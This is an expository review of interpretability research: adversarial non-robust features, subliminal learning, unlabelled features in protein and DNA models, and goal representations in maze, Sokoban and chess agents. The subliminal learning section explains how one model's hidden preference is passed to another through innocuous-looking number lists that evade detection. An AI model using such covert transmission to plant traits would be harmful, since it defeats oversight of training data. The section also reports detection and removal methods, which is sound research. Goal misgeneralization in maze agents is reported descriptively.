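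Some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some, and a new classifier trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are outside classifiers trained on labels. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

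### Real patterns or artefacts

Critics of Ilyas and colleagues tended to regard non-robust features as noise, while defenders saw them as real patterns in the data. Buckner argues that they could also be artefacts, which are reproducible patterns created by an interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, when a train passes, a listener hears its horn drop in pitch, although the horn has not changed. This Doppler effect will mislead a listener who doesn't know about it, but one who does can use it to work out the train's speed.

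An artefact can therefore help with prediction, so the accuracies in the table do not rule this possibility out. Whether it is also an error depends on the purpose. For example, when engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots near the jump, however many waves they add. In a heart recording, the overshoot could help someone time a beat but would mislead someone measuring its exact voltage.

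Buckner takes equally seriously the possibility that non-robust features are real patterns that people can't see. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three, and can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that most people can't. Those contrasts are real and may help explain which birds find mates. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Buckner suggests that evolution gave people a sense of which similarities matter, and that a mature science can outgrow it. If non-robust features supported better predictions, scientists might have good reason to use them even without grasping them intuitively.

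To tell artefacts from real patterns, Buckner recommends applying many different methods to the same data and trusting what all of them find. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is some evidence that the patterns are real, though the networks have a lot in common and might produce the same artefacts. People are also somewhat sensitive to the alterations. Buckner cites a study in which altered images fooled people who saw them only briefly, and another in which people guessed a network's wrong labels far more often than chance.

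The evidence from Ilyas and colleagues is not strong enough to support their conclusion that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to a network that relies on non-robust features. People can use an instrument to understand the extra colours in feathers that they can't see. A non-robust feature might likewise be a simple relationship between neighbouring pixels that anyone could understand once it was measured. It might also depend on thousands of pixels in a way that no short description captures. The mislabelling experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it measured only accuracy and did not isolate any single feature inside a network. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues credit commentators with visualising some useful non-robust features, which is a step towards distinguishing the two cases.

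### A preference hidden in numbers

Language models can also learn from a signal that people miss. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one model can acquire a second model's preferences by training on lists of numbers that the second model wrote. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They discard every reply that has the wrong format or contains anything except such numbers and separators. They train a "student", another copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies without showing it the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?",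 100 times each.

Nief and colleagues found that, in one setting, the share of answers expressing a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which students named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect with other kinds of text, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories, though results varied widely between animals. For example, summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly but did not transmit one for giraffes.

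Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the preference in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that language models could not identify the preference in the data, even with thousands of examples in their prompts.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The preference disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Without the standard opening instruction used in training, which began "You are Qwen", the student named wolves in only 12.9% of answers.

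### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher did. As Egan and colleagues summarise it, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever those outputs are about.

The argument is short if training minimises squared error. Let d be the small change that turned the original weights into the teacher's, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. For a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd. A training step with learning rate η then changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

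d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

The step points partly towards the teacher's change whenever the two outputs differ, and it never points away, because a square can't be negative.

Suppose a student and a teacher both start with two weights of 0, and the teacher's weights have since changed to (1, 2). If a model's response to a number prompt is the sum of its weights, the teacher's response is 3 and the student's is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of training the student to match the teacher's response moves the student's weights to (0.3, 0.3). If the response to a question about cats is the second weight, the student's response rises from 0 to 0.3, closer to the teacher's 2. If that response is instead the second weight minus the first, the student's response stays at 0, while the teacher's is 1.

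The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a student will pick up any particular preference. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses this with a kernel, a measure of how much training on one input changes the output for another. The kernel can be close to zero for some structured inputs, and the transfer then fails.

The theorem does not apply to a student whose starting point differs from its teacher's, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested for transfer more thoroughly, using many versions of Pythia, a small model. Tang and colleagues counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of all the control students, who were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

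| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is well above chance. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. They also found transfer in Pythia when all the weights were trained, so LoRA is not necessary either.

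### What the numbers carry

The numbers might reflect meaningful associations or accidents of the model's weights. As an example of a meaningful association, Hadley and Gultepe suggest that a model with a preference for cats could write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. To test the two explanations, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should disrupt them and weaken it. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. They tried only one version of this test and acknowledge that it doesn't prove accidental connections cause the effect in unaltered models.

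On their account, teachers that love tigers and teachers that love lions need not produce similar numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, in clusters of similar traits. This need not contradict the account, since a student that acquired a preference for tigers might also favour lions because it represents the two animals in similar ways.

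Tang and colleagues tested how much of the signal lies in the frequencies of the numbers. They recorded how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. This removed any information carried by the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt. The new lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models probably depends more on order and context.

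In Pythia, much of the signal is an ordinary statistical pattern. Anyone could read the table of frequencies, although nobody would guess that it meant "dog". The preference is also an ordinary human concept. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the connection between these numbers and that animal may have no compact explanation if it comes from noise in the weights. That would be a different problem for interpretability from an alien concept, because there would be no concept to learn.

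### Finding the preference inside the student

Behavioural experiments revealed subliminal learning, and researchers later used interpretability tools to look for its cause. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average change that the instruction to love an animal made to the teacher's activations, a single direction called a steering vector. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding it to the original model in place of the instruction produced numbers that did transmit the preference. Training had changed the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that change removed more than half of the effect.

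Hadley and Gultepe found no such match in students whose teachers had received an instruction. This might be because they built their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues built theirs from the teacher's instruction. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector directly on the numbers, and it failed to transmit the preference. The two teams mostly used different models, so a single direction may describe the effect well in some models and poorly in others.

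Other researchers have identified the preference without knowing it beforehand. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a student's activations with the original model's on unrelated web text. The average difference, when translated into words, included "cat" and "kitty", and an AI agent given these results correctly described the preference. The paper tests only one subliminally trained model.

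Amjith and colleagues used the student's weights instead. They gave every word w a score:

score of w = sum over m of ‖τ_w · ΔW_m‖²

Here τ_w is the direction for the word in the original model, and ΔW_m is the change that training made to one of its weight matrices. Among 12,688 English words, the correct word ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the students of cat-loving teachers, the top word was "kitten".

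The word alone can be misleading about what the student has learned. When Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats, the students named a cat as an animal they *loved* in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers did. They had learned the topic but mostly not the teacher's attitude to it. But when the teachers hated owls or the colour crimson, their students rarely named these as favourites.

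The preference is harder to find before training. Hadley and Gultepe fed the numbers to the original model and found no trace of the animal in its activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) had more success by optimising the wording of a prompt, and recovered descriptions that named the hidden trait.

The score that Amjith and colleagues use can only return a word from their list. Egan and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need one. They trained students on ten kinds of data from the same teacher and looked for a change in the weights that was nearly the same every time. Skills needed for a particular task should vary more from one kind of data to another. Their estimate is

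trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average weight change)

where S records how the changes vary across datasets. Suppose that, across four datasets, the change along one direction is 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9, and along another it is 8, 8, 2 and 2. The averages are 1 and 5, but the variances are 0.01 and 9. These changes are uncorrelated, so the method simply divides each average by its variance, giving 100 and about 0.56. The small but consistent change dominates.

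Removing the estimated direction from a student suppressed its preference for an animal without harming its performance on the task. When Egan and colleagues instead moved the weights far along that direction, the student began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so they could tell what the direction represented. The method always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists. If moving along it changed a model's behaviour in a way nobody could describe, researchers could still remove the direction without knowing what it represented.

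## Protein and genome models: features that match no known annotation

Protein and genome models learn from sequences that evolution produced, whereas AlphaZero learned chess, a game people invented, even though it used no human games. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, points out that people can't understand a DNA sequence at a glance, as they can a text or an image. Researchers choose which organisms to sequence, but otherwise human concepts enter mainly after training, when researchers compare what a model has learned with what biologists have recorded.

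### How the models learn

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. ESM-2, a protein language model, is a transformer trained only on these strings. Training hides about 15% of the amino acids and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of them from the rest.

Amino acids that are far apart in a protein's chain can touch when it folds. A change in one can then make a matching change in the other advantageous, so the two tend to vary together over evolution. A model that has learned this pattern can predict one from the other, even though its data doesn't describe the protein's shape. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, cite evidence that protein models mostly store patterns of this kind and have not learned the physics of folding.

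*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, presents a model that reads a sequence of bases, the four chemical letters of DNA, and predicts the next one. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion adjustable numbers, was trained on 9.3 trillion bases, and can read a million bases at once. Its training data did not mark where genes begin or what they do.

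### Scoring a match

Simon and Zou trained an SAE on each of the six layers of a small version of ESM-2. Each dictionary has 10,240 features, for activations of 320 numbers. The researchers compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that records where their known parts are. They counted a feature as "on" wherever its activation exceeded a threshold, and scored each pairing of a feature with a concept as follows:

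precision = labelled amino acids where the feature is on ÷ all amino acids where it is on

recall = labelled regions where the feature is on at least once ÷ all labelled regions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is on at 40 amino acids, and 30 of them lie in zinc fingers, small regions that hold a zinc ion. Its precision is 0.75. If the proteins contain ten zinc fingers and the feature is on somewhere in six of them, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.67. Simon and Zou counted a score above 0.5 as a match if it held up on a second set of proteins.

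They calculated recall by region because many features are more specific than the database's labels. One feature is on at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long, and never elsewhere in the test proteins. Counting amino acids would give this feature a recall of 0.011 and an F1 score of about 0.02. Counting regions raises both to 1.

A feature that matches a known annotation can still be mislabeled. For example, three features matched the label for a barrel-shaped part of certain bacterial transport proteins, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the one scoring 0.998 is specific to those proteins, while the other two respond to similar barrels in general.

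In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, about a quarter of the dictionary. Simon and Zou put the share across layers at less than 20%. The matches covered 143 concepts, whereas individual neurons matched only 15. SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights produced no matches, although hundreds of their features each detected a single kind of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, but a feature can have a simple interpretation without reflecting anything the model learned.

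### What happened to the other features

Simon and Zou asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe 1,200 randomly chosen features. They gave Claude each feature's activations on a range of proteins, along with those proteins' database records. Claude then used each description to predict the feature's activations on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72. Claude successfully described one feature for a kind of helix that Swiss-Prot has no label for.

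The test is easier than it sounds because Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, and the records included the protein's name and family. A description that named the right family could do well without explaining which amino acids the feature responds to, or why.

Other features exposed missing labels in Swiss-Prot. One matched the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Every protein that highly activated this feature had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot except one, and InterPro, which combines several databases, does record the Nudix box in that protein. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for the peptidase S1 domain. In both cases, the feature matched a known concept, and one example of that concept was unlabeled.

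Feature f/9047 matched no Swiss-Prot concept. It is active at particular sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these enzymes, the sites are next to known binding sites for magnesium and a sugar-carrying molecule. Simon and Zou suggest that similar enzymes without labels bind the same molecules in the corresponding places, but they left this hypothesis for others to validate.

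### The unmatched share depends on the rule

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, studied the same version of ESM-2 with more kinds of label. They used InterPro's labels for individual amino acids, short sequence patterns, position in the chain, and local geometry, such as how sharply the chain bends. They counted a feature as labelled if any of these predicted its activity better than chance.

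*RumiFold* (2026) applies SAEs to a language model that folds proteins and answers questions about their function. GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions of every feature in an SAE for ESMC, a larger protein model (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*).

| Source and model | What counts as a label | Features labelled |
|---|---|---|
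| Simon and Zou, ESM-2 | F1 above 0.5 for a Swiss-Prot concept | up to 25% |
| Setlur and colleagues, ESM-2 | InterPro label better than chance | 42–68% |
| Setlur and colleagues, ESM-2 | any kind of label better than chance | 87–95% |
| *RumiFold* | the paper's own labelling rule | 13.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, ESMC | a description by GPT-5 | 100% |

The high figures come from lenient rules. Setlur and colleagues also scored how well geometry predicts where a feature is active, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.01. Between 82% and 95% of the geometric matches scored below 0.3, so geometry is partly related to these features but doesn't explain most of their behaviour. ESMC's 100% figure shows only that GPT-5 could write something about every feature.

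Geometry was more useful for separating features that share a label. Four features matched the same InterPro label for a domain found in certain enzymes, but each was active on a different part of the domain. A researcher using only the label would have treated them as four copies of one concept.

In *RumiFold*, only 1.1% of the features in an untrained dictionary had labels, so few of the trained dictionary's labels are likely to be accidents. *RumiFold* also replaced the model's internal values with the trained dictionary's reconstruction of them, and the F1 score of the model's answers about protein function fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. The dictionary therefore preserves nearly everything those answers depend on, even though most of its features have no label. However, the labelled features might account for most of this performance. Reconstructing the values from those features alone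 would test this.

### Evo 2 and the viruses in bacterial genomes

Brixi and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer of Evo 2, using a billion bases from organisms with and without a cell nucleus. They chose known concepts and looked for features that were more active in DNA containing them. They found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for helices in the proteins that genes encode, and for mutations that change how the rest of a gene is read. The features for gene structure also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in the training data.

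This search starts with a human concept, so it doesn't show how many features have no counterpart in biology, and the paper's main text gives no count. But one feature it found, f/19746, doesn't quite fit its name. In the bacterium *E. coli*, it is active on known prophages, which are DNA that some viruses insert into the genomes of bacteria they infect. It is also active on spacers, short pieces of DNA, often from viruses, that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections.

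The feature stayed active when Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers. The scrambled spacers were not viral, so the feature can't have been recognising viral sequences there. The surrounding repeats seem to be enough to activate it. "Prophage" is a useful name for this feature, but the DNA that activates it doesn't necessarily come from a virus.

The feature was also active in regions that geNomad, a standard tool, had not marked as viral. Some of these regions contained genes typical of prophages, and Brixi and colleagues thought the feature could help improve genome annotation. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier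 trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad about 0.79.

Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed by hand 305 regions that classifiers based on various genome models had flagged outside the known prophages. They judged 22 of them (about 7%) to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, belonged to other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. These detections did not come from f/19746, but they are a reason not to assume that an unexplained detection reveals a gap in the database.

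### A disease hypothesis from nine features

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how a model's features suggested a new hypothesis about disease. The model, Pleiades, learned from human DNA and methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help control genes. Its developer, Prima Mente, used it to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood. The training samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

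Goodfire trained an SAE on the last layer of Pleiades and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's predictions. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

The researchers then tested the idea without the neural network. They built a simple statistical model from 11 measures of fragment length at particular places in the genome and applied it to 25 people from a separate study. When comparing a person with Alzheimer's to a person without, the model ranked the pair correctly 78% of the time. A similar model based on methylation managed 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (56–95% for length and 29–79% for methylation),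 so the study does not establish that length is the better signal.

It also doesn't show why length helps. Goodfire acknowledges that length might reflect the disease or just how the data were collected. The model scored 51% on people with Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire says suggests it may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a model that had learned a quirk of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would also fail on Parkinson's data. The model's success on the separate group of 25 is better evidence that it didn't learn such a quirk, but that evidence is still weak.

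Fragment length is easy to understand and measure. Pleiades offered a new use for it, much as AlphaZero seemed to apply familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar positions.

### What an unmatched feature could be

Suppose a feature is strongly active at the same six positions in 300 related bacterial proteins, and Swiss-Prot has no label for those positions. Biologists may know what these positions do but not have recorded it there. Databases have large gaps, partly because finding functional patterns by experiment is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short motifs contained only about 350 in 2025. Searching other databases and the literature takes little effort, and it was enough to resolve the Nudix case.

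The feature could also be an artefact of the SAE. *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, Biohub's guide to its own dictionaries, explains that a small dictionary might use one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc, iron and calcium. Researchers can train new SAEs with different sizes and random starts, and check whether the six positions keep appearing together. If they do, researchers can then change the feature's activation and see whether the model's predictions change.

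Simon and Zou tested ESM-2 features for a pattern in collagen, where the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position. Strengthening these features at one glycine made ESM-2 more likely to predict another glycine three places later. Changing features that simply detect glycine affected only the position where the change was made. Setlur and colleagues switched off 200 features across 947 proteins and found that removing many of them shifted ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch more than removing comparable features did.

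If a feature passes these tests, researchers have identified a representation without interpreting it. The feature might still be useful only for predicting sequences. Related species share many amino acids because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so a model can predict sequences better by tracking ancestry, even at positions that don't affect how the protein works.

An experiment on the protein can help distinguish this from undiscovered biology. Researchers could alter the six positions, measure the protein's stability or activity, and compare the results with changes at other positions where the model gives the original amino acid the same probability. This matching is needed because changing a position that evolution has preserved often damages a protein anyway. If changes at the six positions have a distinctive effect, the feature marks something that matters for the protein's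 stability or activity. If they don't, the feature may reflect ancestry, or the researchers may have measured the wrong property.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* comes close to this test by using existing laboratory data on how well mutated proteins work. Proteins lost more function when a mutation pushed a feature below its normal activation at more positions. The study used features with known labels, but the same calculation would work for unlabeled features.

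*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features associated with heat resistance in small antibody fragments. Some corresponded to known causes of stability, such as bonds between sulphur atoms. Others corresponded to amino acids that nobody had connected with stability. A laboratory could test these features without naming them, by replacing the amino acids and measuring the temperature at which the protein unfolds.

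Researchers can also intervene on an unnamed feature in a language model, but they usually need a person or another model to judge what the change in the text means. With a protein model, they can instead measure a property such as the protein's unfolding temperature, which does not depend on how anyone describes the feature. People still choose what to measure, so a feature tied to a function nobody thinks to test could look useless.

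Such experiments are much slower than finding candidates. Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes but still need laboratory work. Even these candidates came from a keyword search of existing domain labels, so the list would leave out any enzyme whose parts biologists have not yet named.

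## Maze and Sokoban agents: the search for goals

Protein models only make predictions, but many AI systems act, and the people who rely on these systems need to know what the systems are trying to achieve. An agent's goal could be a structure inside it that researchers can find and edit, or just a useful way of describing what the agent does.

### Definitions based on behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes the second view. In what he calls the intentional stance, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when that helps us predict its behaviour. If "it wants the cheese" predicts a mouse's path well, the mouse has that goal, whatever is happening in its brain.

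*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when their actions start to influence the world differently, which requires more than prediction. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes an informal version, in which an agent would change its policy if it were aware of such a difference. Suppose a mouse always turns left to reach some cheese, and someone rearranges the passages so that only a right turn leads there. Once the mouse knows this, it will turn right if it wants the cheese, but keep turning left if it was only following a habit. The goal is the outcome that the change in behaviour preserves. Whether a neural network counts as an agent can depend on whether the system being tested includes its training process. With fixed weights, the network may be unable to detect the change, but it would adapt if training continued.

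MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, and work out how an agent would behave if it pursued high scores with some level of skill and was otherwise as random as possible. They choose the skill level that best predicts the real agent, and compare that prediction with a random guess. For a single decision, the measure is

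goal-directedness = average of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the result is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably.

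The measure requires candidate goals. Researchers who don't know what the agent might be pursuing can search a family of utility functions, but they have to choose the family. A narrow family may leave out the real goal, while a very broad one could include a function that gives 1 point for whatever the mouse does and 0 for anything else. Any predictable behavior, even a twitch, would then get the highest score.

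None of these definitions requires a goal to have a location inside the system. They can also fail to distinguish two goals that have always coincided. If a mouse has only ever found cheese in the top right corner of its mazes, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" predict its past behaviour equally well.

### Cheese or corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment that deliberately made an agent's goal ambiguous. Researchers rewarded the agent for reaching cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

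Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside a related network with 3.5 million parameters, trained on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. This agent's behaviour was more mixed. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Networks whose training region was only one or two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the corner.

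Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, so its choice depended on the maze. Two of them were the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Only the steps should matter to an efficient agent, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. This evidence is thin, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%.

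The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works like a rough map of the maze. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. When they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels also carry some other information that affects the agent.

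Mini and colleagues could often send the agent to a chosen square by setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to 5.5, at the corresponding point in one channel. They measured success by the typical probability of a correct move at each step of the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 across all target squares, or 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. An agent with a 65% chance of the right move at each step would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the usual path to the corner were harder to target. Moving real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese outside these channels.

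Changing the channels redirects the agent, so Mini and colleagues call them goal representations. But changing the agent's information about where the cheese is would also redirect it, without changing its desire for cheese. Another of their experiments fits the view that the channels carry this information. They recorded how the activations changed when cheese was present, and subtracted that difference while the agent was moving. The agent usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more often, which an increased desire for cheese should have done.

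The researchers had also chosen the two destinations to compare, the cheese and the corner. In some mazes the agent went to neither, and an analysis built around these two can't reveal what it was heading for.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. Unlike PlaNet, the network has no separate module for predicting what its actions will do. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and goes through three rounds of computation before each move.

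Bush and colleagues guessed in advance that the network's plan would represent two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be one of the four directions or "never". Linear probes predicted both much better from the network's 32 numbers at a single square than from the raw board.

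The decoded directions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed a short route blocked by a wall, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

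To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random directions of similar size.

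| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' directions clearly did better than random ones, although the random ones succeeded surprisingly often. In every successful case, the agent still put all the boxes on targets, so the intervention changed its plan but not its goal.

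Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description of the plans in a network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found that many correspond directly to a movement. For example, one channel might be active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. They labelled 59 of the channels as path channels. Erasing what these had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement made it take a move the researchers had chosen 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

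The weights between these channels extend a route square by square. If a box is due to move right from one square, the weights activate the same channel on the next square. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. When a box has two possible routes, the more active one suppresses the other. The researchers understood this well enough to make the agent solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the weights that extend routes, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

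Twenty-one channels could not be labeled. Erasing stored information from the whole group that contained them did limited damage, so they probably hold little of the long-term plan. The test is weaker evidence about what they do within a single step, because the network could still recompute their activations from the current board.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They point to its planning process and to the strength of its path activations, which helps determine the route much as an estimate of future reward would. This "value" differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 points for each step, because path activations don't weaken as a route gets longer. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect a box to a target first and then suppress the alternatives.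 The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. Someone searching the activations for a number representing the step penalty would not have found one, even though the agent behaves as if each step carried a penalty.

### Looking ahead in chess

Plans are harder to find when nobody knows what they should contain. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using puzzles with a known solution. It studies Leela without its search procedure. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

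The researchers made small changes to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land was typically enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most important other square had less than a third of that effect on the scale they used. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

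These results come from a selected set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. They excluded puzzles that Leela failed because it might have been considering some other line, and they would not have known which one to look for. Cruz (2025) later found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

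A network won't necessarily follow a plan that researchers find in its activations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* converts the activations at each layer of the chess network Leela into move probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move the highest probability, but the final output did not. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, but later layers replaced the solution, often a sacrifice, with a safer-looking move. When the researchers pushed the activations away from concepts such as king safety, Leela chose the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

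Leela also forecasts the game's result. In 97% of these puzzles, it gave the side to move a better chance after the winning move than after the move it chose. "Leela wants to win" is a good summary of its play, but the network's two outputs can favor different moves. An investigator who found only the forecast and took it for the network's goal would mispredict the move.

### The character and the model behind it

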